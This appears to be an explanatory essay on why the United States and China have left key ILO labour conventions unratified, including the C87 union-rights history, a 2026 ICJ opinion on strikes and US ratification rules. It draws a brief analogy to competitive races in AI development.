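# Why the United States and China Have Not Ratified Key ILO Conventions, and What This Shows About Coordinating on AI

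## What ILO conventions are, and what the two countries have ratified

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for labour and employment. The Treaty of Versailles created it in 1919, and it now has 187 member states. It writes conventions, which are treaties on subjects such as child labour, trade unions and shipowners' liability for sick sailors. A convention binds only the states that ratify it, which means formally accepting it as law. The United States and China are both members and, as two of the ten largest economies, hold permanent seats on the ILO's executive council. Both have left most ILO conventions unratified, including the two main ones on trade union rights.

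The ILO was created partly because of competition between countries. In 1919 a country that shortened the working day or took children out of its mills raised its own employers' costs, and rivals abroad could undercut them. The drafters of the ILO constitution wrote in its preamble that a nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour is "an obstacle in the way of other ..." that wish to improve their own, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The International Labor Organization (ILO)* (2015), a briefing for the US Congress. They feared a race, meaning competition in which each state or firm weakens protections, or declines to adopt them, for fear of losing ground to rivals. A common minimum standard removes that fear if enough competitors adopt it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and the governments that regulate them, now face a similar problem. A developer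 that spends three more months testing a model may lose ground to one that does not, and so may a state that requires the testing. The two states that matter most here are again the United States and China. New institutions for AI are already forming. China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 6 November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The ILO has a century of experience with a question these institutions may face, which is what they can do about a race if a leading power stays outside their main agreements.

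### How a convention comes into being

The ILO is tripartite, so every member state sends delegates for its government, employers and workers to the annual International Labour Conference. The government has two voting delegates, and employers and workers have one each. The US employers' delegate comes from the US Council for International Business, and the workers' delegate comes from the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Delegates vote as individuals, so a country's worker delegate may vote for a text that its government opposes.

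A convention begins when the ILO's Governing Body places a subject on the conference's agenda. The Governing Body is an executive council of 56 members (28 from governments, 14 from employers and 14 from workers). The ILO's secretariat then surveys national law and practice, puts questions to governments, employers and unions, and prepares a draft. The conference usually discusses the draft in two successive years. Delegates negotiate amendments between the opening of the second discussion and the final vote, and UN Today's *How are international labour standards born* describes negotiations that run overnight. Adoption requires two-thirds of the votes cast. The latest convention, on digital platform work, passed in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions and the United States in the minority, according to RealClearWorld's *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO* (2026).

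Voting for a convention does not bind a state to it. Every member, however it voted, must submit the new convention within twelve months to the authority that can act on it, normally its parliament. The parliament may reject the convention or never act on it, and the ILO can only ask about the delay.

A government ratifies a convention by depositing a formal instrument with the ILO's Director-General. It cannot attach reservations that exempt it from particular clauses, as it could under many other treaties, but some conventions contain options, such as a choice of minimum age.

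Most conventions enter into force twelve months after two states have ratified them. Britain ratified the 1948 convention on union rights (C87) on 27 June 1949 and Norway on 4 July 1949, so both became bound on 4 July 1950, according to the Dutch government treaty database's entry for the *Convention concerning Freedom of Association and Protection of the Right to Organise*. Each state that ratifies later becomes bound twelve months after its own ratification. States can also leave a convention, typically in a window that opens every ten years. Singapore denounced the convention on the abolition of forced labour (C105) in 1979, and Malaysia did the same in 1990, according to the same database's entry for the *Convention concerning the abolition of forced labour*.

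The conference also adopts recommendations, by the same two-thirds majority. States cannot ratify recommendations and are not legally bound to follow them, but governments must still put them before their parliaments. Some recommendations stand alone, while others add detail to a convention adopted at the same time, as Recommendation No. 166 does for C158, on dismissal.

### How the ILO supervises what states have accepted

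A country that ratifies an ILO convention must report on it at intervals that depend on which of three classes the convention belongs to. The ten fundamental conventions cover union rights, forced labour, child labour, discrimination and workplace safety. The four governance conventions cover labour inspection, employment policy and tripartite consultation. The rest are technical. According to ITCILO, the ILO's training centre in Turin, reports are currently due every three years for fundamental and governance conventions and every six years for technical ones. Governments send copies of their reports to unions and employers' organisations, which may add comments. These comments matter in practice because ministries seldom volunteer information about their own failures.

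The Committee of Experts, a panel of independent jurists, reads the reports and publishes observations on how each state applies what it has ratified. A tripartite committee of the conference then calls some governments to answer in public. eTrade for all (2026) reported that in June 2026 this committee examined 23 country cases and held special sittings on Belarus and Myanmar. Separately, a union or employers' organisation may file a representation alleging that a state has broken a convention it ratified, and a state may file a complaint against another over a convention both have ratified.

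These procedures do not lead to fines. The ILO's strongest measure is Article 33 of its constitution, which lets the conference take whatever action it thinks "wise and expedient" to secure compliance. The conference first used this power in 1999 and 2000, over forced labour in Myanmar. It cut off technical cooperation, shut Myanmar out of ILO meetings and asked other international organisations to reconsider their assistance. Myanmar regained its standing in 2013, after it rolled back the rules that authorised forced labour.

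In its 1998 Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work, the ILO affirmed that all members must respect the principles behind the fundamental conventions, including those they have not ratified, as "an obligation arising from the very fact of membership in the Organization". Members must also report on the fundamental conventions they have not ratified and on what is preventing ratification. The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association hears complaints about union rights against any member, whether or not it has ratified the relevant conventions.

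### What each country has accepted

There were eight fundamental conventions until June 2022, when the conference added two on occupational safety and health, C155 and C187. The years below show when each country ratified a convention.

| Convention | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| C29 (1930) | Forced labour | Not ratified | 2022 |
| C87 (1948) | Freedom of association and the right to organise | Not ratified | Not ratified |
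| C98 (1949) | Protection of union members; collective bargaining | Not ratified | Not ratified |
| C100 (1951) | Equal pay for men and women | Not ratified | 1990 |
| C105 (1957) | Abolition of forced labour | 1991 | 2022 |
| C111 (1958) | Discrimination in employment | Not ratified | 2006 |
| C138 (1973) | Minimum age for work | Not ratified | 1999 |
| C155 (1981) | Occupational safety and health | Not ratified | 2007 |
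| C182 (1999) | Worst forms of child labour | 1999 | 2002 |
| C187 (2006) | National framework for safety and health | Not ratified | Not ratified |

China has ratified all the fundamental conventions on forced labour, child labour and discrimination, and one of the two on safety, but neither of the two on unions. The United States has ratified one of the two on forced labour and one of the two on child labour, but none on unions, discrimination or safety. The three that neither country has ratified are C87 and C98, on unions, and C187, on safety. Their histories differ even on these, since an American president sent C87 to the Senate in 1949, where it has been pending ever since.

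The number of fundamental conventions China has ratified also rose quickly, partly through reclassification. At the start of 2022 it had ratified four of the eight. It gained a fifth when the ILO classed C155 as fundamental, because China had ratified that convention fifteen years earlier, when it was an ordinary technical one. On 12 August 2022 China deposited its ratifications of C29 and C105, which brought the number to seven and its total across all ILO conventions to 28, according to the ILO (2022). France, Greece and Japan ratified C155 later still, between February and April 2026, according to the Dutch government treaty database's *Convention Concerning Occupational Safety and Health and the Working Environment*.

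The American total is 14. The Congressional Research Service put the average at about 43 per member state in 2015, and it has probably crept up since, though slowly. Figures in ITCILO's *Normative Webinar* (2025) imply about 64 new ratifications between October 2024 and December 2025, or one for every three members. China is thus well below the average and the United States at about a third of it. Some comparisons help to place them:

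| State | Conventions ratified | C87 | C98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | More than 130 | 1977 | 1977 |
| Brazil | More than 90 | Not ratified | 1952 |
| India | 47 | Not ratified | Not ratified |
| Philippines | 40 | 1953 | 1953 |
| China | 28 | Not ratified | Not ratified |
| United States | 14 | Not ratified | Not ratified |

Spain is one of the countries that have ratified the most ILO conventions. The Philippine figure includes nine of the ten fundamental conventions and comes from the *List of Maritime-Related ILO Conventions Ratified by the Philippines* (2024) by MARINA, the country's maritime regulator. The dates for C98 come from the *Convention concerning the Application of the Principles of the Right to Organise* in the Dutch government's treaty database.

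Brazil has ratified more than three times as many conventions as China, and it ratified the convention on collective bargaining in 1952, but it has not ratified C87. These totals are therefore an imperfect measure of enthusiasm. India has ratified neither of the two union conventions, though it has ratified six of the other fundamental ones. Brazil, India, China and the United States together have about two-fifths of the world's population. Since several large states have not ratified C87, conditions peculiar to the United States or China cannot be the whole explanation for why those two haven't.

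### The rest of the two lists

Seven of the 14 American ratifications concern work at sea: officers' certificates, paid holidays for seafarers, shipowners' liability, hours on board, minimum age, the certification of able seamen, and general standards on merchant ships. Another, C80, only revised the closing articles of earlier conventions. Besides these and the two fundamental conventions, the United States ratified C144, on tripartite consultation, in June 1988, and three others on labour administration, labour statistics and safety in mines. The mines convention, C176, was the last it ratified, in 2001.

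Of the 14 conventions the United States has ratified, ten were in force in June 2026, by RealClearWorld's count. The other four are all maritime: C54 and C57 never received enough ratifications to take effect, and the ILO has abrogated C53 and C74 as obsolete. ITCILO lists three of the remaining ten, the maritime conventions C55, C58 and C147, as outdated. Excluding those three and C80, which is administrative, leaves six conventions in force that the ILO still regards as current and that set requirements for how the United States treats workers or runs labour policy.

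Fourteen of China's 28 ratifications date from before 1949, when the Republic of China governed the mainland. After its defeat, that government moved to Taipei and continued to ratify conventions in China's name. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention (No. 100) concerning equal remuneration for men and women workers* (1958), for example, has an entry for "China" under C100 that year. When the People's Republic took up its place in the ILO in the 1980s, it took over the 14 earlier ratifications and refused to recognise the later ones, in a declaration that reached the ILO on 3 August 1984, according to the United Nations Treaty Series. It then ratified C100 itself, on 2 November 1990 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990), so the table above gives 1990 rather than 1958.

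The inherited conventions mostly cover typical labour concerns of the 1920s and 1930s, such as weekly rest in industry, machinery for fixing minimum wages, compensation for foreign workers after accidents, seamen's contracts, and the marking of weights on heavy packages. C11 gives farm workers the same rights of association as industrial workers, which adds little where industrial workers have few such rights. Since 1984 China has chosen to ratify 14 more, made up of seven fundamental conventions and seven others on employment policy, tripartite consultation, labour administration, the employment of disabled people, safety in construction, safety with chemicals, and seafaring.

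The last of these, the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, consolidated dozens of older texts into one. Skuld's *China ratifies Maritime Labour Convention 2006 (MLC)* (2015) reported that China became the 68th state to ratify it, on 12 November 2015, and had a merchant fleet of about 3,000 ships and more than 250,000 seafarers to cover. The United States has not ratified it and remains bound by the older C147. Ratifying the new convention automatically ended a state's obligations under the ones it replaced. India's ratification of C22, on seamen's contracts, ended this way in 2016, according to VVGNLI, an Indian government labour institute, and China's ended for the same reason. China, too, therefore has fewer conventions in force than it has ratified, but in this case the drop reflects a stronger commitment.

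Only five conventions appear on both countries' lists: C80, C105, C144, C150 (on labour administration) and C182.

### What the count leaves out

The number of conventions a country has ratified measures its legal commitments, but it is a poor guide to working conditions, which may be better or worse than the count suggests. The Congressional Research Service observed that American labour law covers virtually all the principles in the ILO conventions, ratified or not. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, goes further in RealClearWorld, calling the ILO "largely superfluous" for a country with strong labour laws. China ratified both forced-labour conventions in 2022, but a 2026 ILO report pointed to evidence of coercive labour-transfer programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet.

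Schaefer's confidence in American law is open to dispute. The International Trade Union Confederation rates 151 countries each year on 97 indicators drawn from ILO conventions and case law. In 2026 it gave the United States a 4, for "systematic violations of rights", the country's worst rating since the index began, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The American Dream, on a Watchlist* (2026). A poor rating is unsurprising, because the confederation represents unions and judges the United States against standards on organising that the country never accepted. Still, the rating is evidence against the idea that American practice already matches the conventions and lacks only formal ratification.

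Child labour is a fairer test, because the United States has ratified C182, which requires it to keep children out of work likely to harm their health or safety. Human Rights Watch's *New Report Shows the US Making Little Progress on Child Labor* (2026) drew attention to findings that US states are not doing nearly enough to protect children from dangerous work. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, had already resolved in July to seek a formal representation to the ILO alleging that the United States is in breach of C182. AFT (2026) names the AFL-CIO and Education International, a global federation of teachers' unions, as the bodies that should file it. Ratification did not keep American children out of dangerous jobs, but it did give the unions a treaty to invoke. They would not have one for a complaint about the minimum age for work, because the United States has never ratified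 C138.

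## The union-rights convention that has waited in the US Senate since 1949

American unions helped create C87, the 1948 convention on freedom of association and the right to organise. In 1947 the American Federation of Labor and the World Federation of Trade Unions pressed the United Nations to act on trade union rights, and the UN passed the subject to the ILO, according to the International Court of Justice's opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). The International Labour Conference adopted the convention in San Francisco in July 1948 by 127 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The American government, employer and worker delegates all voted for it, as the law professor Steve Charnovitz noted in *The ILO Convention on Freedom of Association and Its Future* (2008).

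C87 broadly protects workers against governments. Article 2 gives workers and employers, "without distinction whatsoever", the right to form and join organisations of their own choosing without asking permission. Article 3 lets those organisations write their own rules, elect their own officers and organise their own activities, and bars public authorities from interfering. Article 9 lets each country decide how far these guarantees extend to the armed forces and the police. The word "strike" does not appear in the convention. A companion convention, C98, followed in 1949. It requires protection against employers who punish union members or meddle in unions, and it requires governments to promote voluntary collective bargaining.

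President Truman sent C87 to the Senate on 27 August 1949. Secretary of State Dean Acheson wrote the letter of transmittal, according to Third World Network's *ILO workers' rights convention not priority for ratification* (2009). The submission also included a legal assessment by the Secretary of Labor, written on behalf of his own department, the State and Justice Departments, and three other agencies. He advised that "no new Federal legislation or revision of existing Federal law is necessary" for the United States to comply, as quoted in McIntyre and Bodah's *The United States and ILO Conventions 87 and 98* (2006).

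That advice assumed that C87 did not cover strikes. While governments were drafting the convention, the ILO had asked them whether recognising public officials' right to organise should leave open the question of their right to strike. The United States replied that it should, and that trying to settle the question in this convention would be undesirable. An administration that read C87 this way could more easily tell the Senate that American law already complied.

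The Senate has never voted on the convention. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's web page tracking the treaty, *Convention No. 87 Concerning Freedom of Association*, still lists 27 August 1949 as the date of the last action.

### The Bricker campaign and the long silence

Opposition began before the treaty reached the Senate. The Daughters of the American Revolution, a conservative women's society, denounced it in April 1949. Many employers also objected, even though their own delegate had voted for the convention. They saw C87 as a way around the Taft-Hartley Act, which Congress had passed over Truman's veto in 1947. That act amended the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the main statute on private-sector unions and bargaining, to restrict what unions could do.

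They had some legal grounds for worry. Under the US Constitution, a ratified treaty has the same rank as an act of Congress. If it is self-executing, meaning that courts can apply it without further legislation, it overrides state law and any earlier federal statute that conflicts with it. In 1920 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty, although a lower court had struck down a similar law passed without one. In 1948 the Court overturned a California law against land ownership by certain aliens, and four justices cited the UN Charter among their reasons. Some conservatives feared that UN treaties would next undo racial segregation or employers' property rights.

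Senator John Bricker of Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment in 1951 to limit the president's power to make treaties. He portrayed the ILO as a tool of socialism, and at the Senate hearings three business representatives spoke against ILO conventions, particularly C87. George Bennett, a lawyer at the Labor Department, had already answered many of the constitutional objections in Bennett (1951), *Constitutional Problems of the International Labor Organization*. He pointed out that European states had been signing labour treaties since 1882 and that the United States had signed several of its own. He also explained that a treaty could not authorise anything the Constitution forbade, and that Congress could override a treaty by passing a later statute. These were good answers to the charge that ILO treaties were unconstitutional, but they were less reassuring to an employer who feared that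 C87 would displace Taft-Hartley and that a later Congress might not restore it.

No version of the amendment passed, though one failed in the Senate by one vote in February 1954. McIntyre and Bodah, labour economists at the University of Rhode Island, argue that the campaign succeeded anyway, because later governments avoided any convention that might change existing law.

The executive branch reviewed C87 again, and in October 1980 the Solicitor of Labor, the Labor Department's chief lawyer, concluded that it "may unequivocally be ratified" without changing any law. He offered two precautions for anyone still worried about what courts might do. The Senate could declare the convention non-self-executing, so that judges could not use it to strike down statutes. It could also record an understanding that the United States accepted the obligations only as far as Congress's power over commerce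 reached. The declaration would work under American law, but the understanding is more doubtful because the ILO might well treat such a limit as a forbidden reservation.

Four years later Edward Potter reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a book published by the Labor Policy Association, an employers' group. The US Council for International Business (USCIB), which represents American employers at the ILO, based its position on Potter's analysis. When a Senate committee held hearings on the ILO in 1985, Secretary of State George Shultz told it that the poor American record on ratification sent the message "do as we say, not as we do". Orrin Hatch, who chaired the committee, also favoured ratifying some ILO conventions, but he worried about upsetting the "delicate balance" of American labour law. The United States soon began to ratify again, but only conventions that required no change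 in the law.

C87 and C98 were not among them. According to USCIB's *U.S. Ratification of ILO Core Labor Standards* (2007), nobody had submitted either one to the panel that screens conventions for conflicts with American law. The paper listed C111, on discrimination, as the only fundamental convention pending in the Senate, although C87 had been there for 58 years. In May 2009 the Obama administration sent the Senate its list of treaties for action. According to Opinio Juris' *Comparing Obama and Bush's Treaty Priorities* (2009), both that list and George W. Bush's included C111 but not C87. Charnovitz complained about C87's omission in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Obama Administration Begs Off Freedom of Association Commitments* (2009), and asked why the United States was pressing Colombia to honour a convention it would not ratify itself.

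### Which of the conflicts are real

Potter listed twelve ways in which C87 would change American law and ten more for C98. The Solicitor of Labor had found none for C87. They disagreed because they worked from different sources. The Solicitor's conclusion is easiest to defend from the text of the convention, which is brief and general. Potter relied heavily on how the ILO's supervisory bodies had interpreted that text over three decades. He also warned, correctly, that the ILO rather than the ratifying government would judge whether the United States complied. Some of his predictions hold up better than others, and five issues account for most of the dispute.

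**Workers outside the NLRA.** The NLRA does not cover supervisors, independent contractors, farm workers, domestic workers or public employees. Article 2 of C87 makes no such exceptions, and Potter concluded that ratification could require similar protection for several of these groups. The American government has argued that excluded workers still enjoy freedom of association under the First Amendment. In a 1994 report to a UN committee, the State Department wrote that exclusion means "only" that they cannot use the NLRA's procedures to enforce their rights. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2000 report *Unfair Advantage* that a right without enforcement can be violated with impunity. For example, a supervisor may lawfully join a union, but federal labour law generally will not help her if her employer fires her for it.

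The constitutional right narrows the conflict with C87, which is mostly about government interference, but does little to resolve the one with C98, which calls for protection against employers. Some states also deny public employees collective bargaining altogether. In 1993 the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association told the United States that all public-service workers should be able to bargain except those "engaged in the administration of the State". A senior official in a government department might fall within that exception, but a teacher would not. This conflict remains and is probably the hardest to fix, because many states would have to change their laws.

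Section 9(a) of the NLRA makes the union that wins majority support in a workplace unit the **exclusive representative** of everyone in it, including those who voted against it. The employer cannot bargain with a rival union for some of those workers. The ILO's Committee of Experts has found that C87 requires countries to let minority unions function and at least represent their own members in individual grievances. Potter's argument that this would fundamentally undercut the majority union seems too strong, because on USCIB's own summary the ILO's minimum demand concerns individual grievances, and the majority union could remain the only union that negotiates the contract. Section 9(a) still conflicts with C87, but a modest amendment might resolve this. Unions as well as employers might resist it, since established unions benefit from the present rule.

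**Employers' speech.** Section 8(c), which Taft-Hartley added, lets an employer argue against a union as long as it does not threaten workers or promise them benefits. Potter claimed that C87 would repeal this protection and effectively force employers to stay neutral. He overstated his case, because the First Amendment protects much of this speech whatever the NLRA provides, and no treaty can override it. The ILO has criticised the United States over unequal access to workers. An employer can address them every day at the workplace but can usually keep outside organisers off its property. In 1992 the Committee on Freedom of Association asked the United States to guarantee union representatives access to workplaces, with due respect for the rights of property and management. Human Rights Watch made the same complaint. C87 would therefore not ban employers' speech, but a narrower conflict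 remains over who else may speak to workers.

American law restricts secondary boycotts, in which a union puts pressure on a firm other than the one it is in dispute with. If workers are on strike at a parts factory, for example, their union generally may not call a strike at a car maker to make it stop buying the parts. The law also forbids most "hot cargo" agreements, in which an employer promises in advance not to handle goods from a firm in dispute. Potter thought C87 would limit the first prohibition and repeal the second. C87 mentions neither, so the conflict depends on whether the convention protects strikes and, if it does, how far that protection extends to workers whose own employer is not involved in the dispute. The Committee of Experts has said that workers should be able to strike in sympathy where the original strike is lawful. On that reading, the American rules are too broad.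 The conflict probably remains, though its extent is uncertain.

**Permanent replacement of strikers.** American employers may not dismiss workers for striking over pay, but since a 1938 Supreme Court ruling they have been able to hire permanent replacements and keep them after the strike ends. The strikers must then wait for vacancies, which for them may differ little from being dismissed. In 1991 the Committee on Freedom of Association found that hiring outsiders to replace strikers for an indeterminate period "entails a risk of derogation from the right to strike". This may be the clearest of the five conflicts, though USCIB's summary of Potter does not single it out.

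Some other items on Potter's list were weak from the start. He warned that C87 would stop Congress from restricting Communists' participation in unions, but in 1965 the Supreme Court had struck down the federal ban on Communists holding union office. He also warned that C87 would end limits on unions' political spending, but the ILO finding he cited was against laws that prohibit *all* political activity by unions, and American law does not do that.

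Until 1999 the American government told the ILO that its law was in general conformity with both conventions. That year it acknowledged that parts of the system "fail to fully protect the rights to organize and bargain collectively" of all employees. As evidence it cited the frequent firing of union activists, organisers' lack of access to employees, weak remedies and the lack of protection for strikers. This admission is hard to reconcile with the claim that ratification is unnecessary because the United States already observes the principles. It also suggests that, from a worker's point of view, some of the legal conflicts employers cite against ratification are reasons to change the law. McIntyre and Bodah note that neither unions nor employers have treated Hatch's "delicate balance" as settled. Unions tried to repeal Taft-Hartley and later to ban the permanent replacement of strikers,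 while employers sought to loosen the rules on company-sponsored labour organisations.

Nearly all the American rules in dispute were already law when Truman sent C87 to the Senate. Exclusive representation dates from 1935, permanent replacement from 1938, and the rules on supervisors, employers' speech and secondary boycotts from 1947. The main change after 1949 was in how the ILO interpreted C87's requirements, particularly on strikes.

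### The Court's opinion of May 2026

In 1952 the Committee on Freedom of Association called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights, though it did not yet connect that right with C87. The Committee of Experts suggested in 1959 that a ban on strikes might breach the convention, and by 1992 it said explicitly that Article 3 covers strikes. Employers' representatives began to contest this reading in 1989. At the 2012 conference they refused to discuss cases involving the right to strike. They and the workers' group could not agree on which countries to examine, so the conference committee responsible for these reviews examined none that year.

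Jeffrey Vogt, a union-side lawyer, argues that employers had accepted for decades that C87 protected strikes, and changed their minds once national courts and trade agreements began to rely on the ILO's interpretations. The Court's history of the dispute suggests a more gradual change, since it dates the employers' challenge from 1989. But Vogt's point about consequences is plausible, because employers have more reason to contest an interpretation that a judge might apply to their companies than one that matters only within the ILO.

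In November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body voted to ask the International Court of Justice whether C87 protects "the right to strike of workers and their organizations". The vote was 33 to 21 with 2 abstentions, according to *The Right to Strike*, an analysis from the Brazilian foreign-policy institute CEBRI. On 21 May 2026 the Court answered yes, by ten votes to four. The American judge, Sarah Cleveland, was in the majority and the Chinese judge, Xue Hanqin, dissented, though judges do not vote on behalf of their countries.

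The majority began with the words of the convention. Article 3 gives unions the right to organise their "activities", and Article 10 describes a union as a body for furthering and defending its members' interests. Unions commonly strike for that purpose, so strikes can fall within the ordinary meaning of the text. The convention limits its guarantees in some respects, such as for the police and the armed forces, but it does not exclude strikes. Protecting strikes also fits the convention's aim of improving working conditions through freedom of association.

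The Court then considered two UN human rights treaties from 1966. One expressly protects the right to strike, and the other protects freedom of association, which its supervisory committee has long taken to include strikes. Both refer to C87. Nearly every state that has ratified C87 belongs to at least one of the two treaties, and the Court took this as evidence of a shared understanding. Only the Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia belong to neither. For the first three, the Court cited statements or legislation on strikes. For Saint Lucia, it relied on there being no sign that the country had objected, which is thin evidence of agreement.

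Other material confirmed the Court's conclusion. Most states that have ratified C87 accept that it covers strikes. So do the ILO's supervisory bodies, and the Court said it could give their views "great weight". Employers had cited the records of the 1948 negotiations as evidence that the drafters left strikes out on purpose, but the Court found that the discussion had been mostly about public officials and had left the general question open.

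All four dissenters thought that the rules for interpreting treaties, strictly applied, did not support the majority. They argued that the word "activities" did not compel the majority's reading and that several governments had objected clearly and persistently. They also disagreed with the majority about what the 1966 treaty that protects strikes implies. Because it lists the right to strike separately from the right to form unions, its drafters seem to have regarded them as different rights. This is a serious argument. *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?* (Pradhan, 2026) accepts the majority's result but questions how the majority dealt with states' consent.

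The Court's opinion is narrow and advisory, so it does not bind states. The Court did not rule on the content or scope of the right to strike, or on the conditions for using it. This left open whether a country may allow permanent replacements for strikers, ban secondary boycotts or forbid civil servants to strike. The Court also did not decide whether the Committee of Experts has authority to work out such details. The workers' group had first proposed a question about that, but it was dropped from the resolution before the Governing Body voted.

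Although the United States has not ratified C87, it asked to take part, and the Court agreed. The United States filed a written statement in May 2024 and comments that September. On 8 September 2025, four weeks before the hearings and under a new administration, it withdrew both and asked the Court not to publish them. The opinion gives no reason for the withdrawal. Britain had also withdrawn its written statement but, unlike the United States, it still sent lawyers to argue at the hearings. The State Department had for years written in its human rights reports on other countries that the right of association includes the right to strike, but the United States ended up taking no position on that reading before the Court.

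### What ratification would now cost

Before the International Court of Justice gave its opinion, an administration that wanted to ratify C87 could have told senators that the text did not mention strikes and that the Committee of Experts had no authority to add them. Employers made much the same argument in Geneva. That argument would now be hard to make, because the ILO constitution names the Court as the body that settles disputes over what conventions mean. Nor could the United States exclude strikes by a reservation. The administration could not honestly repeat the Labor Secretary's 1949 assurance unchanged. It would have to tell the Senate that permanent replacement of strikers, secondary boycotts and the bans on strikes by public employees all raise questions under the convention, and that the supervisory bodies have already criticised some of these rules.

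The opinion does not worsen the other conflicts, which concern farm workers, supervisors and organisers' access to workplaces. If the Senate took the Solicitor's first precaution and declared the convention non-self-executing, ratification would not let American judges strike down the NLRA. But the United States could then be found to have broken a treaty it had ratified. The leading American employer representative at the ILO once objected to this kind of supervision, warning that "this machinery is not in our control".

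McIntyre and Bodah reply that the United States already faces international criticism without having ratified. By their count, the Committee on Freedom of Association had by 2006 issued 32 decisions in cases involving the country. But this criticism has had little consequence for the United States. According to Human Rights Watch, the government took no action to carry out the committee's recommendations. Ratification would make similar findings harder to dismiss, because they would concern a legal obligation the United States had accepted.

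The disadvantages of staying out may also have grown slightly. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, in *International Court of Justice Recognizes the Right to Strike*, written for the clients of an employers' law firm, expect unions to use the opinion to press American companies, especially those operating abroad, to follow ILO standards. But pressure on companies gives senators little reason to act. Ratification needs two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all of them vote. In 1992 and 1994, unions could not get the 60 votes needed to end debate on an ordinary bill to ban the permanent replacement of strikers.

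## The American rule against ratifying anything that would change US law

The government's screening panel has never received C87 or C98, but it has examined other ILO conventions. It checks whether the United States could ratify each one without changing any federal or state law, and if not, the convention goes no further.

The rule dates from 1985. Five years earlier President Carter had set up the President's Committee on the ILO, which the Secretary of Labor chairs. Its other members are the Secretaries of State and Commerce, two White House advisers (on national security and economic policy), and the presidents of the AFL-CIO and the US Council for International Business (USCIB). In October 1985 the committee unanimously agreed on three ground rules:

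1. Government, employers and unions will together examine each convention on its merits.
2. If a convention differs from federal law or practice, the normal legislative process will deal with the difference.
3. The federal government does not intend to change state law by ratifying ILO conventions, and the examination will look for conflicts with state law.

The Senate wrote these rules into its 1988 resolution consenting to C144, on tripartite consultation. The second rule is stricter in practice than as written. Its wording would let Congress amend a statute first and the Senate approve the convention afterwards, but USCIB describes an agreement under which no convention goes to the Senate if ratifying it would require any change in federal or state law. The ILO's Washington office read the resolution in much the same way in *Promoting Better Working Conditions* (2003). The difference may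 matter little, because anyone who opposes a change in the law can block the amendment and then cite the unamended law as a reason not to ratify.

The rule was originally a way to restart ratification. By 1987 the United States had ratified only seven conventions, and governments it criticised at the ILO liked to point this out, according to the American Bar Association's *Report on ILO Convention No. 144* (1987). President Reagan told the Senate that ratifying C144 would make the country less vulnerable to this reply. Ratification would also require nothing new, because the President's Committee already provided the consultation that C144 requires. Reagan signed the ratification in May 1988, the first a president had signed since 1953, according to Geracioti's *Workers of the World* (1989). The United States ratified seven conventions between 1988 and 2001, as many as in the previous five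 decades. Employers could accept this because the ground rules ensured that none of the seven would alter American labour law.

### Where a convention can stop

After the ILO adopts a convention, the President's Committee decides whether to consider it for ratification. If so, a subcommittee called the Tripartite Advisory Panel on International Labor Standards (TAPILS) does the legal review. The Solicitor of Labor chairs the panel, which also includes the legal advisers of the State and Commerce Departments and lawyers for the AFL-CIO and USCIB. Other departments send lawyers when a convention concerns their work. TAPILS decides by consensus, so one member can hold up a favourable report.

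Unions and employers formally have the same power to veto a convention, but the veto helps employers more because on most ILO subjects they are the side that prefers the law as it stands. The AFL-CIO cannot secure ratification of a convention it supports if an employers' lawyer finds a conflict with existing law.

If TAPILS finds no obstacle, the President's Committee recommends ratification. The Secretary of Labor then sends the file to the State Department and other agencies for their agreement, which an agency can delay by not replying. The Secretary of State passes the file to the president, who submits the convention to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee must vote to report it before the full chamber considers it. Approval takes a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators can defeat a convention. If the Senate approves, the president signs the instrument of ratification and the government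 deposits it in Geneva.

### The states as a reason

States make much of American labour law. They set the terms for their own employees, run most of the country's prisons and have their own rules on children's work, so a convention may conflict with the law of some states and not others. Since the ILO does not accept reservations, the United States cannot ratify a convention and exempt the states whose laws conflict with it.

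The ILO constitution makes some allowance for federal countries. Its original text let them treat certain conventions as recommendations only, and Congress cited that provision when the United States joined in 1934, according to McIntyre and Bodah. Congress also specified that membership would not oblige the country to treat ILO proposals as more than recommendations, as Schaefer and Pletka (2021) noted in *International Labor Organization*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The current provision, Article 19(7), is narrower. If a federal government considers a convention suitable for federal action, it has the same duties as any other member. If it thinks the subject belongs to its states or provinces, it must refer the convention to them within 18 months, consult them and report to the ILO on their laws, but it need not ratify. Once it ratifies, the federal government is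 responsible for compliance throughout the country.

Federalism explains less than American officials have sometimes implied. Even in the 1930s, lawyers doubted that the original provision covered the United States, because the 1920 migratory-bird ruling had held that treaties can extend federal power. The third ground rule accordingly describes Washington's intentions rather than its powers. Georges Minet, an ILO official in New York, told Geracioti that the federal argument was an "excuse" and that free-market ideology was the real obstacle. That seems too dismissive, since a treaty that overrode the laws of thirty states would have to win over many of those states' senators. But this difficulty is political, and other federations have dealt with it. Canada, which leaves most labour law to its provinces, ratified C138, on the minimum age for work, in 2016.

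### Six conventions under the rule

The rule produced quite different results for the six fundamental conventions on forced labour, child labour and discrimination:

| Convention | Subject | Adopted by the ILO | Sent to the Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C29 | Forced labour | 1930 | No | Review suspended |
| C100 | Equal pay | 1951 | No | Conflict noted in 1984 |
| C105 | Abolition of forced labour | 1957 | 1963 | Ratified 1991 |
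| C111 | Discrimination | 1958 | 1998 | Still pending |
| C138 | Minimum age | 1973 | No | Review suspended in 1991 |
| C182 | Worst forms of child labour | 1999 | 1999 | Ratified 1999 |

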